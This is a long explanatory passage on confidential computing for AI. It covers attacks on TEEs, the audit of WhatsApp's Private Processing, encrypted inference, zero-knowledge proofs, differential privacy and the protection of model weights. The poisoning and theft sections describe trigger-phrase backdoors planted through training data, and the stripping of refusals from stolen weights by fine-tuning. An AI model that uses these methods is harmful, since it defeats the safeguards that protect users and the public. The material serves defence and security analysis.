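An administrator can also attack a TEE without going near the machine. One way is to use side channels, which are by-products of a computation, such as its timing or power use, that reveal information about the data. Gloria Z cites Spectre and Foreshadow, which exploit the way processors run instructions before it is clear that the program needs them, and CounterSEVeillance, which infers secrets from the performance counters on AMD chips. A related attack, PlunderVolt, lowers the processor's voltage to cause errors that reveal keys. Chip makers can usually patch such flaws, though some fixes slow the processor.

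On older AMD chips, the hypervisor could read a confidential virtual machine's encrypted memory, so it could look for repeated ciphertexts without any interposer. The 2024 attack HyperTheft extracted model weights through this kind of leak. AMD's newest chips hide the ciphertext from the hypervisor. TEE.fail gets around this protection by using an interposer to read the ciphertext on its way to memory, which an administrator working remotely cannot do.

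Language models add their own side channel, because encrypting an answer does not hide its length. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, point out that engineers at a company could train a model to give unusually long answers to requests containing certain keywords, then identify those requests by watching network traffic. The suggested fix is to pad answers so that more of them have the same length. Meta has not adopted it, arguing that a sophisticated attack would reveal very little about users the attacker could not identify.

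Firmware flaws can be more serious because the firmware takes part in signing the attestation. Chip makers issue patches, but a verifier then has to know that a machine has installed them, and compromised firmware may lie about its version. AMD's solution for SEV-SNP is to derive the signing key from the version number. In simplified form, the chip holds a root secret, s₂₅₅, and computes

sᵢ₋₁ = H(sᵢ)

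repeatedly, with H a hash function. Firmware version 7 receives s₇. From this it can compute s₆ and everything below, but it cannot work backwards to s₈. An attacker who breaks version 7 can therefore never sign as version 8, unless he obtains the root.

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used only software to obtain the root on Milan, AMD's first generation of server chips with SEV-SNP. The attacker must control the host and be able to rewrite its firmware, as a cloud administrator might. With the root, the attacker can forge valid reports for any firmware version, so requiring the latest one doesn't help. Shen and Qin reported one flaw to AMD in January 2026 and another in April, and AMD has published a notice about the first. For the second, they mostly propose changes to the hardware or to boot code that nobody can alter after manufacture. A cautious verifier might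 therefore refuse Milan chips. Shen and Qin did not demonstrate the attack on later generations.

Most software flaws are easier to deal with than this. For example, AMD has released updates against CacheWarp and StackWarp, two flaws that let a malicious host corrupt the execution of a confidential virtual machine.

### What the measurement leaves out

The guarantee can fail even if no one breaks the hardware. If the measurement omits a setting that changes how the program behaves, two machines can pass attestation with the same measurement while doing quite different things.

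Hess and colleagues at Trail of Bits audited Private Processing, which summarises WhatsApp messages in TEEs on AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Six consultants spent twelve engineer-weeks on the audit in February 2025, before Private Processing launched, with full access to the source code and working machines. They assumed that the attackers might be Meta's own engineers. They found 28 issues and rated eight as high severity.

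One of the eight involved a settings file that the virtual machine loaded from the host. An engineer with access to the host could use the file to make the system load malicious code at startup. That code would run inside the TEE and could copy out users' messages. Because the measurement did not cover the file, WhatsApp would still receive a valid attestation. Meta now restricts what the file may contain and rejects dangerous settings.

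Another involved ACPI tables, which tell an operating system what hardware is present. A virtual machine gets these tables from the hypervisor, and they can include small programs that the kernel runs. Nobody had measured them, so a malicious hypervisor could describe a fake device and use it to read or alter protected memory. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) says Meta wrote a custom bootloader to check the tables. According to the Ritual engineer, Google's cloud also supplies these tables without publishing signed values to compare them with, although TDX can measure them if configured to.

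The app on the user's phone had gaps as well:

- It accepted the patch level that the firmware reported instead of checking it against AMD's certificate, so compromised old firmware could pass as new.
- It did not require a nonce in each report, so an attacker who broke into one TEE once could save its report and connection keys, then run a fake server anywhere with them.
- It did not check that the processor belonged to Meta, so a key stolen from some other AMD machine could have served to impersonate the service.

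Meta fixed the first two and has since published the identities of its authorised machines in an external log. The auditors also found that the service did not verify the GPUs' attestations, and recommended another review once Meta had finished GPU verification.

The hardest problem was the build process. Outsiders could not rebuild the virtual machine's image from source, and some of its components had been compiled by hand. The auditors believed a single engineer could have added a backdoor that even Meta's security staff would probably never find. Meta has since automated the builds, but the image is still not fully reproducible.

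Meta resolved 16 of the 28 issues and partly resolved four. The eight it left unresolved were all of low or informational severity. The auditors found no sign that Meta could read messages during processing or keep them afterwards. That is good evidence about the software they examined, but Meta paid for the work, and the auditors did not attempt physical attacks or examine AMD's and NVIDIA's firmware. Trail of Bits attributes the flaws to the implementation rather than the idea of a TEE, and expects other deployments to have the same flaws. If so, a valid attestation from a service that no outsider has audited is weak evidence of privacy.

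The same gap can appear when a company hashes a model's weights to prove which model it is running. Gloria Z warns that if the rules do not fix the order of the weights, or if the program takes the hash too early in loading, two models that behave differently could share a hash.

### Faults in the approved program

A complete measurement identifies the exact program that was launched, but that program may still have bugs. The measurement is a hash taken at launch, so an attacker who later exploits a flaw in the kernel can change files or disable checks without changing the hash.

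Confidential virtual machines are particularly exposed because the host supplies so much of what they depend on. In the Heckler and WeSee attacks, a malicious hypervisor sends interrupts, which make a processor pause its current work to handle something else, and exploits the way the kernel inside the virtual machine responds. Programmers wrote ordinary kernels assuming that the hardware beneath them would behave correctly, but a kernel in a TEE has to treat every message from the host as a possible attack.

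AI software adds its own bugs. WhatsApp's service originally loaded its models from pickle files, a common Python format that can contain executable code as well as numbers. An engineer could have hidden code in these files to leak users' messages. Reviewers would have had trouble finding it, since malicious code is easier to disguise in a model file than in source code. Meta fixed this before launch.

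### Who vouches for the chip?

Even if the measurement is complete, the program is sound and the machine is physically guarded, the user still relies on a certificate from Intel, AMD or NVIDIA. The user can't check that certificate independently, because the same company created or certified the signing key and designed the circuits that protect it. A thief or dishonest employee with the company's certification key could forge reports.

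A government might also demand the keys. The US government can use a national security letter to demand records from a company and forbid it to tell the customer, and it issued more than 11,000 of these letters in 2023. The Ritual engineer's essay argues that a cloud company under such an order could intercept encrypted data, and that a chip maker could be made to hand over keys. With both, the government could read the data. The engineer calls the part about chip makers speculative, because it assumes that Intel and AMD keep the root secrets of the chips they sell. It is also unclear whether a demand for records would extend to signing keys. But a state with enough leverage over a company may not need such a letter to get them.

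Spreading trust over several companies helps more with verification than with secrecy. If chips from three makers run the same computation, one uncompromised chip is enough to reveal that another has given a false result, but any compromised chip could leak a secret stored on all three. Gloria Z also mentions physically unclonable functions, which derive a chip's identity from tiny accidental differences in its manufacture. The chip maker would then not have to create an identifying secret and write it into the chip.

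Gloria Z considers hardware auditability the biggest obstacle to using TEEs in AI governance. Outsiders can't see how most of these chips work. Shen and Qin had to reverse-engineer AMD's security processor because no public documentation explains how it protects the root secret. Openness seems to help. After AMD published part of that processor's firmware in 2023, an independent researcher found several flaws in it, including typing errors and missing input checks.

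OpenTitan and Caliptra apply this openness to the hardware. OpenTitan is an open design for a root of trust, the small component that holds keys and checks the first software to run. Caliptra is a similar design for building into larger processors. Some open designs are already in commercial products, such as Chromebooks. With an open root of trust, independent engineers could examine the circuits that store secrets, record measurements and sign reports. If Milan's root of trust had been open, they might have noticed that it lets firmware write to the area holding the root secret.

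An open design would let users trust the chip maker's engineering on evidence instead of reputation. They would still depend on the maker's factories to build the chip to that design and on its handling of the keys, which somebody would still have to certify. TEE.fail would also still work, because an open design would not change how the main processor encrypts memory.

### Which attackers can a TEE withstand?

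The table assumes a current Intel or AMD server whose users check its attestation properly.

| Attacker | What the TEE withstands | What can still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Remote intruder who has taken over the host's operating system | Reading the protected memory directly, or replacing measured software unnoticed | Side channels, unmeasured settings, and bugs in the approved program |
| Administrator of the host | The same direct attacks, if the firmware is patched | All of the above, with more control over settings, interrupts and firmware. On AMD's older Milan chips, forged attestations |
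| Insider with physical access | Simple copying of the memory's contents, which are encrypted | Interposer attacks that extract keys and allow forged attestations. Guards and lists of approved chips are the main defence |
| State with leverage over a chip maker | Very little, if the state can also control or compel the operator | False certificates, copies of chip keys, or a hidden flaw in the design |

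## What can encrypted computation, proofs and differential privacy do instead?

A TEE has to decrypt a prompt before the processor can work on it, so a flaw in the chip or a stolen key can expose the prompt. Homomorphic encryption and secure multi-party computation avoid this because the readable prompt never leaves the user's device, but they run language models thousands of times slower than ordinary computing does. Zero-knowledge proofs are instead used for verification, and differential privacy protects the training data.

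### Calculating on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption lets a server combine two ciphertexts into a third that decrypts to the right answer. If E(a) is an encryption of a, the additive case is

E(a) + E(b) = E(a + b)

where the plus sign on the left stands for some operation on ciphertexts, which in certain schemes is a multiplication. The server needs no secret key for this and learns neither number.

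In a toy scheme, far too weak for real use, the user picks the secret key 1001. To encrypt a digit, she adds a random multiple of 10 and a random multiple of 1001. To decrypt, she divides the result by 1001 and takes the last digit of the remainder.

E(2) = 2 + 30 + 5 × 1001 = 5037
E(3) = 3 + 10 + 7 × 1001 = 7020

The server adds the two ciphertexts and gets 12,057. The user divides by 1001, finds a remainder of 45 and takes its last digit, 5, as the answer. Multiplication works too. Dividing 5037 × 7020 by 1001 leaves a remainder of 416, so the answer is 6.

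The random multiples of 10 disguise the digit, and cryptographers call them noise. The noise was 30 and 10 in the two inputs, but it is 40 in the sum and 410 in the product. If the server multiplies by E(2) again, the user needs to recover 416 × 32 = 13,312 to read the correct digit. That is larger than 1001, so the user gets a remainder of 299 and reads 9, when the last digit of 2 × 3 × 2 is 2. Real schemes use polynomials with thousands of coefficients, but they too allow only a limited number of multiplications in a row.

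Craig Gentry found the way around this limit, according to *Considerations for using Privacy Preserving Machine Learning Techniques for Safeguards*, a report on nuclear inspections by Martindale, Stewart and colleagues (2020). His method, called bootstrapping, refreshes a ciphertext partway through so that the calculation can continue. In effect, the server runs the decryption procedure under encryption, using an encrypted copy of the key. This allows calculations of any length, but each refresh takes a lot of computation.

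### Why transformers are expensive to encrypt

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which alternate matrix multiplications with non-linear steps. Matrix multiplications suit homomorphic encryption because they consist of sums and products. The non-linear steps are harder because softmax, which turns a list of scores into proportions, needs exponentials and a division, and normalization needs a square root. CKKS, the usual scheme for encrypted language models, can only add, multiply and shift numbers around inside a ciphertext, as Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues explain in *Cerium* (2025).

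Engineers therefore replace each non-linear function with a polynomial that approximates it over some range of inputs. A wider range needs a higher-degree polynomial, which takes more multiplications. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a bound in which the degree grows in proportion to the width of the range. Language models need a especially wide range because the polynomial has to cover a few intermediate values that are far larger than the rest.

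For softmax, Fan and colleagues shrink the scores until they fit a narrow range, then undo the shrinking with an identity:

Softmax(2x)ᵢ = Softmax(x)ᵢ² / Σⱼ Softmax(x)ⱼ²

Suppose the softmax of the shrunken scores is 0.25 and 0.75. Squaring these gives 0.0625 and 0.5625, and dividing each by their total gives 0.1 and 0.9, which is the softmax of scores twice as large. Most layers of the model need two rounds of squaring and dividing, and the last layer needs five. Each round uses up more of the multiplications the ciphertext allows, so the server has to bootstrap sooner.

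The polynomials themselves take little time. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the time needed to generate one token with Llama-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Each layer takes 3.02 seconds on a GPU, including 1.78 seconds for bootstrapping and only 0.05 seconds for softmax, normalization and the activation function together.

Matrix multiplications also slow encrypted inference, so the common explanation that non-linear functions make it slow is only partly right. When Fan and colleagues adapted an existing design to the same model, linear steps took three quarters of a layer's time, largely because the server kept converting the model's weights into the format that the encryption requires. Their own system reuses the converted weights, but linear steps still take about half the time.

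### How slow is encrypted inference?

A language model first processes the whole prompt, then generates the answer one token at a time. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the newest measurements of the first stage. For Llama-3-8B and a prompt of 128 private tokens, roughly a paragraph, its system takes 94.5 seconds on one H100 GPU and 25.3 seconds on eight. Fan and colleagues' open-source system takes 366.4 seconds on one H100 for a prompt of the same length.

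Generating the answer is the larger problem. Yu and colleagues added up the timings of the model's parts and estimated that each token would take 1.61 minutes on an A100, an older GPU. At that rate, a 200-token answer would take more than five hours.

Memory is another obstacle. Jayashankar and colleagues calculate that the weights and other data for Llama-3-8B would fill 112 terabytes in the usual encrypted-computation format. They compressed the weights about a hundredfold without loss and processed a prompt in 43 seconds on several GPUs.

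Progress has been quick, though. CryptoNets, a 2016 system, needed 250 seconds to run a small network that recognised handwritten digits. In work published in 2025, BERT-Base, a language model with about 110 million parameters that classifies text, took 602 seconds on one A100, and work by You and colleagues has cut that to 24.6 seconds. On eight H100s it takes 4.94 seconds, which might be tolerable for sorting medical records or checking a single sensitive document. The encryption also reduces accuracy only slightly. In Yu and colleagues' tests, Llama-3-8B with approximated non-linear functions did about as well as the original on two standard datasets.

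In return for the wait, the user keeps the prompt and the answer hidden from the server, and doesn't have to trust the chip, its maker or the data centre's guards. The memory-tapping devices that defeat TEEs would pick up only ciphertext. Privacy depends instead on the assumption that nobody can efficiently solve a mathematical problem called ring learning with errors. The lengths of the prompt and the answer are still visible to the server.

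These systems protect only the user, however. In all of them, the server holds the model's weights in readable form, so an intruder can copy them as easily as from any ordinary server. Jayashankar and colleagues exclude model theft from their threat model, along with dishonest servers, which could run a different calculation.

### Splitting a secret between computers

Secure multi-party computation can hide the weights as well as the prompt. One common method, secret sharing, splits every number into random pieces and gives each computer one piece.

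Suppose a user wants two servers to compute 3x + 2y, where x = 7 and y = 12, and all arithmetic keeps only the last two digits. She splits 7 into 61 and 46, which add up to 107, and splits 12 into 85 and 27, which add up to 112. She sends 61 and 85 to server A, and 46 and 27 to server B.

Server A: 3 × 61 + 2 × 85 = 353, which becomes 53
Server B: 3 × 46 + 2 × 27 = 192, which becomes 92

The servers return their results, and the user adds 53 and 92 to get 145, then keeps the last two digits. The result is 45, which equals 3 × 7 + 2 × 12. Server A saw only 61 and 85, which the user chose at random, and server B's numbers look just as random to anyone who doesn't have A's.

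A layer of a neural network consists largely of such weighted sums. If the weights are public, the servers can compute them without exchanging a single message. If the weights are secret too, each server holds only a share of them, and the product becomes

(w_A + w_B)(x_A + x_B) = w_A x_A + w_A x_B + w_B x_A + w_B x_B

Each of the two middle terms combines a number from A with a number from B, so the servers have to exchange disguised values to compute them. Non-linear functions take several rounds of such messages, and a language model has dozens of layers.

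*From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of ways to check AI services, reports that PUMA was the first system to run a 7-billion-parameter model in this way. It took about five minutes to generate each token on three computers. Most experiments since have used models of about BERT's size. *FuseFSS* (2026), for instance, ran BERT-large on two RTX PRO 6000 GPUs, one for each party, and was about a quarter faster than the best earlier system of its kind.

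*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (2026) extrapolates from measurements of 20 systems to a model with 70 billion parameters. Ordinary inference at that size takes tens of milliseconds per token, and private inference would take 1,000 to 100,000 times longer. A token that now takes 30 milliseconds would therefore take between 30 seconds and 50 minutes. This is a projection, since none of the 20 systems had been run on a model that large, but even 30 seconds per token would be too slow for a chatbot.

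The security depends on who the parties are. If an AI company hires two outside firms to run the servers, the firms could combine their shares and read everything. If the user is one of the two parties herself, she doesn't have to trust an outside firm, but her device has to keep up with the protocol throughout. Many protocols also assume that every party follows the rules and at most tries to learn something from the messages it receives. Protecting against parties that cheat takes more computation and communication.

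The overhead of computing on encrypted data can tempt companies to leave some of it unencrypted. *Confidential Computing or Cryptographic Computing?* mentions companies that claimed to run complex database queries and machine learning efficiently on encrypted data. The paper looked into a few of them and found that they decrypted part of the data or did part of the processing on unencrypted data.

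### Proving which model answered

Encryption doesn't let a user check which model produced her answer. A provider could charge for its best model and quietly run a cheaper one, and she might not notice. With a zero-knowledge proof, the provider can prove which model it ran without revealing the weights to her.

The provider starts by publishing a commitment to the weights W:

c = H(W, r)

The provider first publishes c = H(W, r), where W is the model's weights, H is a hash function and r is a secret random number. The provider can't later find different weights that fit the same c, and c reveals nothing useful about W. For each prompt x, the provider then returns the answer y with a proof that there exist a W and an r such that H(W, r) = c and f_W(x) = y, where f_W is the model with weights W.

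The user could in principle check the answer by running the model herself, but she has neither the weights nor the hardware. Proof systems save her most of the work by checking calculations at random points. Suppose the provider claims that two matrices A and B multiply to give C:

A = (1 2; 3 4), B = (5 6; 7 8), C = (19 22; 43 50)

The user picks a random vector, such as (2, 3). Multiplying it by B gives (28, 38), and multiplying that by A gives (104, 236). Multiplying (2, 3) by C also gives (104, 236), so the claim passes. If the provider had changed the 50 to 51, the last number would be 239 and the check would fail. For large matrices, this check takes far less work than multiplying A by B, and a provider who doesn't know the vector in advance has almost no chance of passing with a wrong result. A zero-knowledge proof uses related checks on committed values, so the user never sees the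 matrices.

Producing the proof is the slow part. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports tests of an existing system, zkLLM, on Llama-2-7B. zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to prove one run of the model, hundreds of times longer than the run itself, which a modern GPU can complete in well under a second. The proof was only 183 kilobytes and took 2.36 seconds to check.

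Softmax and similar functions are difficult to handle in proofs, as they are in encryption, because they don't reduce neatly to addition and multiplication. *NanoZK* (2026) replaces them with tables of precomputed values and proves each layer separately. It is intended for medical or legal decisions that can wait a few minutes, and it leaves live conversation to TEEs and other methods.

Providers can reduce the computation required by proving less. In the method from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the provider commits to every intermediate value of a run, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals only the values along a path through the network. A user can check them in about 12 milliseconds, but this check can miss tampering elsewhere in the run, and the provider has to disclose the weights along the path. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design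 for commercial AI services, proves only a sample of the matrix multiplications and keeps the weights hidden. In models that use only some of their components for each token, the provider doesn't have to prove anything about the unused ones.

The name "zero-knowledge" can mislead buyers. Allen and colleagues point out that people often use it for any short, easily checked proof, including ones that hide nothing. Even a true zero-knowledge proof of inference hides the weights from the user but doesn't hide the prompt from the provider, who has to read it to run the model.

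### Correct execution and good behaviour

Like the certificate for the self-driving car, a valid proof shows that the model ran correctly, not that it behaves well. The proof would still be valid if the committed weights contained a hidden backdoor.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) points out that proofs of inference also don't show how the provider obtained the weights. A company could commit to a model that it trained on stolen data or secretly altered after a safety test. In theory, the company could prove that it ran a declared training procedure on declared data. But the proof would have to cover every training step, and the work grows with the number of steps and the width of the model. *zkLLMPoT* calls a straightforward version of this proof unrealistic for today's language models and instead proves the result of a test that an auditor chooses.

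A proof becomes useful for safety once someone has examined the committed model and found it acceptable, because it can then show users that they are getting that model.

### Limiting what one record can change

Differential privacy protects people whose data is used to train a model. Language models sometimes memorise passages from their training data, so a stranger who asks the right question may get someone's phone number. Encrypting the computation can't prevent this, because the leak comes from the finished model.

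Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in a single record. A randomised training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

For example, the outcome could be that the trained model recites a particular phone number. With ε = 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so if the model would have a 1% chance of reciting the number when the record is missing, it has at most a 1.65% chance, plus δ, when the record is there. The δ term allows for rare failures of the bound, and engineers set it much smaller than one divided by the number of records. When δ is zero, the guarantee is called pure differential privacy.

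Ordinary training computes a gradient, a list of small adjustments to the weights that would improve the model's predictions on a batch of examples. Private training changes this step:

1. Compute a separate gradient for each example in a randomly chosen batch.
2. Clip each gradient. If its length exceeds a limit C, shrink it to length C. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
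3. Add the clipped gradients together.
4. Add random noise to every coordinate of the sum, in proportion to C.
5. Divide by the size of the batch and update the weights.
6. Keep account of the privacy lost so far, since every step adds to ε and δ.

Clipping ensures that no example can move the model far, and the noise hides the small push that remains.

*VaultGemma* (2025) presents a Google language model with 1 billion parameters, trained with differential privacy from start to finish on the same mixture of data as the company's Gemma 2 models. Many developers apply differential privacy only when they adapt an existing model to sensitive data. According to the paper, this creates a false sense of security, because the original model may already have memorised personal details, and later private training doesn't erase them.

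Differentially private training makes a model perform worse because the added noise can be much larger than the useful signal. If the noise in each of a billion coordinates has a standard deviation of C, its total length is about √1,000,000,000 × C, or 31,600 C. The sum of 1,000 gradients, each clipped to length C, has a length of at most 1,000 C, less than a thirtieth of that. Training can tolerate some of this noise because it averages out over many steps. Beyond that, developers need either enormous batches, which require more computing power, or less noise, which weakens the privacy guarantee. *Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2024) left differential privacy out of its detailed comparison, citing more serious trade-offs in model performance than with TEEs or homomorphic encryption.

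Clipping also affects unusual examples most. The model still learns facts that appear in thousands of documents, but it mostly doesn't learn those that appear in only one, whether that is a home address or a rare but valuable piece of medical knowledge. Someone who downloads the finished model can't easily tell whether the developer added the noise, so the privacy guarantee depends on the developer's word or on some other check of the training run.

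### Does private training also stop poisoned data?

An attacker can poison a model by planting records in its training data, for example to make it ignore its safety training whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase. Differentially private training keeps any single record from changing the model much, so it ought to limit the damage.

It does, up to a point. Imagine replacing the clean records with planted ones, one at a time. Under pure differential privacy, each replacement multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, so k planted records multiply it by at most

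e^ε × e^ε × … × e^ε = e^(kε)

With ε = 0.5 and k = 4, the limit is e², or about 7.4. If clean training would produce the hidden behaviour once in 1,000 runs, training with four planted records can produce it at most 7.4 times in 1,000. This protection holds for any attack, including unknown ones.

But the limit grows exponentially with the number of planted records. At ε = 0.5, ten records raise it to about 148 in 1,000. At fourteen it passes 1,000 in 1,000, so the guarantee no longer excludes anything. At the weaker setting of ε = 2, four records are enough to do this. If δ isn't zero, its contribution grows too. For ε = 0.5 and four records, the extra term is almost ten times δ, which is harmless only if δ is tiny.

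An attacker who can publish web pages that end up in a training set may be able to plant hundreds of records. If a differential privacy guarantee treats each passage of text as one record, a person who writes a thousand passages has a thousand records. A guarantee that covers everything from one contributor would protect much better against poisoning, but developers often can't tell which pages on the open web come from the same person.

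The formula gives a worst case, so clipping and noise may weaken an attack even well past the point where the guarantee becomes meaningless, but a developer would have to test for that. They weaken useful lessons just as much. If a developer adds four examples to teach a model to refuse a rare and dangerous request, private training limits their influence too. Private training also does nothing about bad behaviour that a model picks up from thousands of ordinary records.

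### Federated learning and the updates nobody sees

In federated learning, as *Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* describes it, each participant sends a server its updated model and the number of examples it trained on. The server averages the models, weighting each by its number of examples. A dishonest participant can send a harmful update and exaggerate the number of examples to give the update more weight.

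A server that has access to individual updates can check for suspicious ones. But updates can reveal the data used to compute them, so engineers often add secure aggregation, a form of multi-party computation in which the server can compute only their total. Each pair of participants agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts, so the numbers cancel in the total.

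Suppose hospitals A, B and C want to send updates of 4, 5 and 90, and C's update is malicious. A and B agree on the number 30, A and C on 18, and B and C on 55.

A sends 4 + 30 + 18 = 52
B sends 5 − 30 + 55 = 30
C sends 90 − 18 − 55 = 17

The server adds these up and gets 99, the correct total of the three updates, because the random numbers cancel. It cannot tell that the 90 came from C, whose message is the smallest of the three. With only three hospitals, a total of 99 might look odd, but among thousands of phones a few harmful updates would be hard to spot.

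Differential privacy can limit sabotage, while secure aggregation can hide it. The clipping used in differential privacy limits every participant's influence, harmful or not. Secure aggregation conceals individual updates, which protects an honest hospital's patients and a saboteur equally. The two methods are also awkward to combine, because a server can't clip an update it can't see and a malicious participant won't clip its own.

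One solution is to check updates without reading them. *Confidential Computing or Cryptographic Computing?* describes a system that counted Covid exposure notifications from phones. Before adding up the encrypted reports, its servers checked that each one had the expected format and fell within set limits. A similar check would have rejected the 90, but it would let through a harmful update small enough to look normal. Alternatively, the server could collect the updates inside a TEE, where an approved program checks each one for signs of tampering and releases only the total, but participants would then have to trust the hardware.

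### How the costs compare with a TEE

The measurements in the table come from different models and machines, so only the large differences mean much.

| Method | What it hides | What the user relies on | Cost for a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE | Prompt and weights, from the machine's operator | The chip maker, the approved program and the machine's guards | Often a few percent less throughput for long answers |
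| Homomorphic encryption | Prompt and answer, from the server | A mathematical assumption, and a server that runs the right program | 8 billion parameters: 25.3 seconds for a 128-token prompt on eight H100s, or about 97 seconds per generated token on one A100 |
| Secure multi-party computation | Prompt and weights, from each party | Parties that don't pool their shares | 7 billion parameters: about 5 minutes per token with three parties |
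| Zero-knowledge proof of inference | Weights, from the user | The cryptography behind the commitment and the proof | 7 billion parameters: 388 seconds to prove one run |
| Differential privacy | Individual training records, from anyone who uses the model | A developer who really added the noise | A less capable model, or far larger batches in training |

For private conversations with a large model, a TEE is the only one of these methods fast enough today. Making homomorphic encryption a thousand times faster would close the projected speed gap for a model with 70 billion parameters only under the most optimistic estimate, and the leading models are larger. Training a large model under encryption is even further off. *Confidential Computing or Cryptographic Computing?* cites a 2021 estimate that multi-party training of a moderate-sized image classifier could take years.

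The cryptographic methods are already practical for small calculations. Companies such as Coinbase and Fireblocks use multi-party computation to protect cryptocurrency wallets, where the calculation is signing with a short secret key. An AI company could similarly split the key that decrypts its model's weights among several machines, so that an intruder would have to break into more than one. But once a TEE has received the key and decrypted the weights, the weights are only as safe as that TEE.

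## Do these technologies keep model weights from being stolen?

Confidential computing makes weights harder to steal while a model is running, mainly for administrators and intruders on the host machine. But a thief needs only one readable copy, and the weights also exist during training, in storage and in backups.

### Why theft matters for safety

A developer that serves a model from its own machines can refuse dangerous requests, close abusers' accounts and withdraw the model. None of this works on a stolen copy. The copy may still refuse some requests, because developers train refusals into the weights. However, Gekker and colleagues point to research in which a little further training removed such safeguards and left the model's abilities intact. A cleverly worded prompt can also get past a safeguard temporarily, but a thief who retrains the copy once can pass it on without the safeguards.

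A developer can't recall a stolen copy of the weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND, an American research organisation, counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. The report also compares GPT-4's reported training cost of $78 million with the cost of running a model of that kind, which was less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief would also need the model's architecture, but might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

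### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers a system can probably withstand. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers | Some of the measures for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Access controls and a log of who opened the weights |
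| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, never on laptops, with the keys in a key management system |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Few copies, which staff can use only through software that hinders copying |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Confidential computing where available, and hardware limits on outgoing data |
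| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, except for the copies serving customers |

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about what would stop the most capable attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND says SL5 is not yet achievable. The upper levels are therefore informed judgements about what should work, and nobody has tested them against the attackers they are meant to stop.

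For SL4 and SL5, Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise RAND's demands on confidential computing in three points:

- The TEE must include protection against physical attacks.
- The key that encrypts the weights must be generated inside the TEE and stored there.
- The code in the TEE must be fixed in advance, audited and signed, and the audit must establish that it uses the weights only as the AI work requires.

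Today's Intel and AMD servers fail the first demand because their makers exclude attacks on the memory bus from the chips' threat model. A company can put guards around the servers, but the TEE itself still falls short of what RAND asked for. The second demand is difficult to meet on TEEs that have no permanent storage. The third mostly takes labour.

### What has changed since 2024

The experts overwhelmingly regarded confidential computing as an important next step, but RAND judged in mid-2024 that it was not ready for production. That judgement is out of date for inference on a single server, where the loss of speed is now often small. But the technology's vulnerability to physical attacks looks worse than it did then, because researchers have since shown how cheap those attacks can be.

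RAND's later guidance adds no new requirements for protecting weights. *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* defines the terms and lists products. It also repeats a digital asset storage company's claim that enclaves are tamper-proof against physical access, but the attacks of autumn 2025 contradict that claim. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the five levels to the techniques and know-how behind a model. A TEE can do little to protect these, since an employee can reveal some of them in a short conversation.

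In their July 2026 agenda, Gekker and colleagues rank confidential computing highly but say that TEEs were not built to withstand sustained attack by the most capable adversaries. They rank a possible successor, the secure weight module, eighth. It would be a tamper-resistant device that stores the weights and does all the computing on them. It would use fixed circuits for inference, with no operating system, hypervisor or general-purpose instructions. One part of its memory would hold the weights, another would hold prompts and answers, and no pathway would carry weights from the first to the second. Because the device would have so few functions, engineers might be able to prove mathematically that it is secure, which is probably impractical for an ordinary GPU. Nobody has built one, and firms estimate that the tamper resistance alone would take 18 months to four years to develop.

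The SL5 Task Force has begun to turn the top level into a specification. Its draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to a billion dollars. It puts the weights in "Weight Enclaves". Each enclave is a separate network inside one guarded building, not a TEE, but the AI chips in it need TEE-like features.

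Current chips don't fully meet the draft's requirements. The draft requires the accelerator to shut out the host computer by itself, but NVIDIA's Blackwell relies partly on a TEE in the CPU to do this. It also requires tamper protection wherever weights are readable, including in the accelerator's cores and memory. The task force hopes to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, while Gekker and colleagues expect it to take more than five years.

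### Following the weights from training to backup

**Training.** Weights become valuable well before training ends. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to protect them during this stage. A developer can train on ordinary but well-defended servers, then encrypt the result and immediately destroy every readable copy, or it can train inside TEEs so that no readable copy exists outside them. The first is feasible now but leaves the weights exposed for the whole run. The second relies on confidential computing, which remains unproven at the scale of a frontier training run.

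**Research.** Staff then fine-tune the model, test it and study its internals, which all require access to the weights. TEEs could protect this work too, but the code for experiments changes daily, so it is much harder to audit than an approved program that does one fixed job.

**Storage.** Encrypted weights can be stored on an ordinary disk, without a TEE, as long as the key is safe. But a thief could copy the file and keep it until the key leaks or someone breaks the cipher. The weights lose commercial value as newer models appear, though a model that could help build a weapon might stay dangerous for longer.

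**Deployment.** This is the stage that TEEs cover best, because the weights are readable only inside the TEE.

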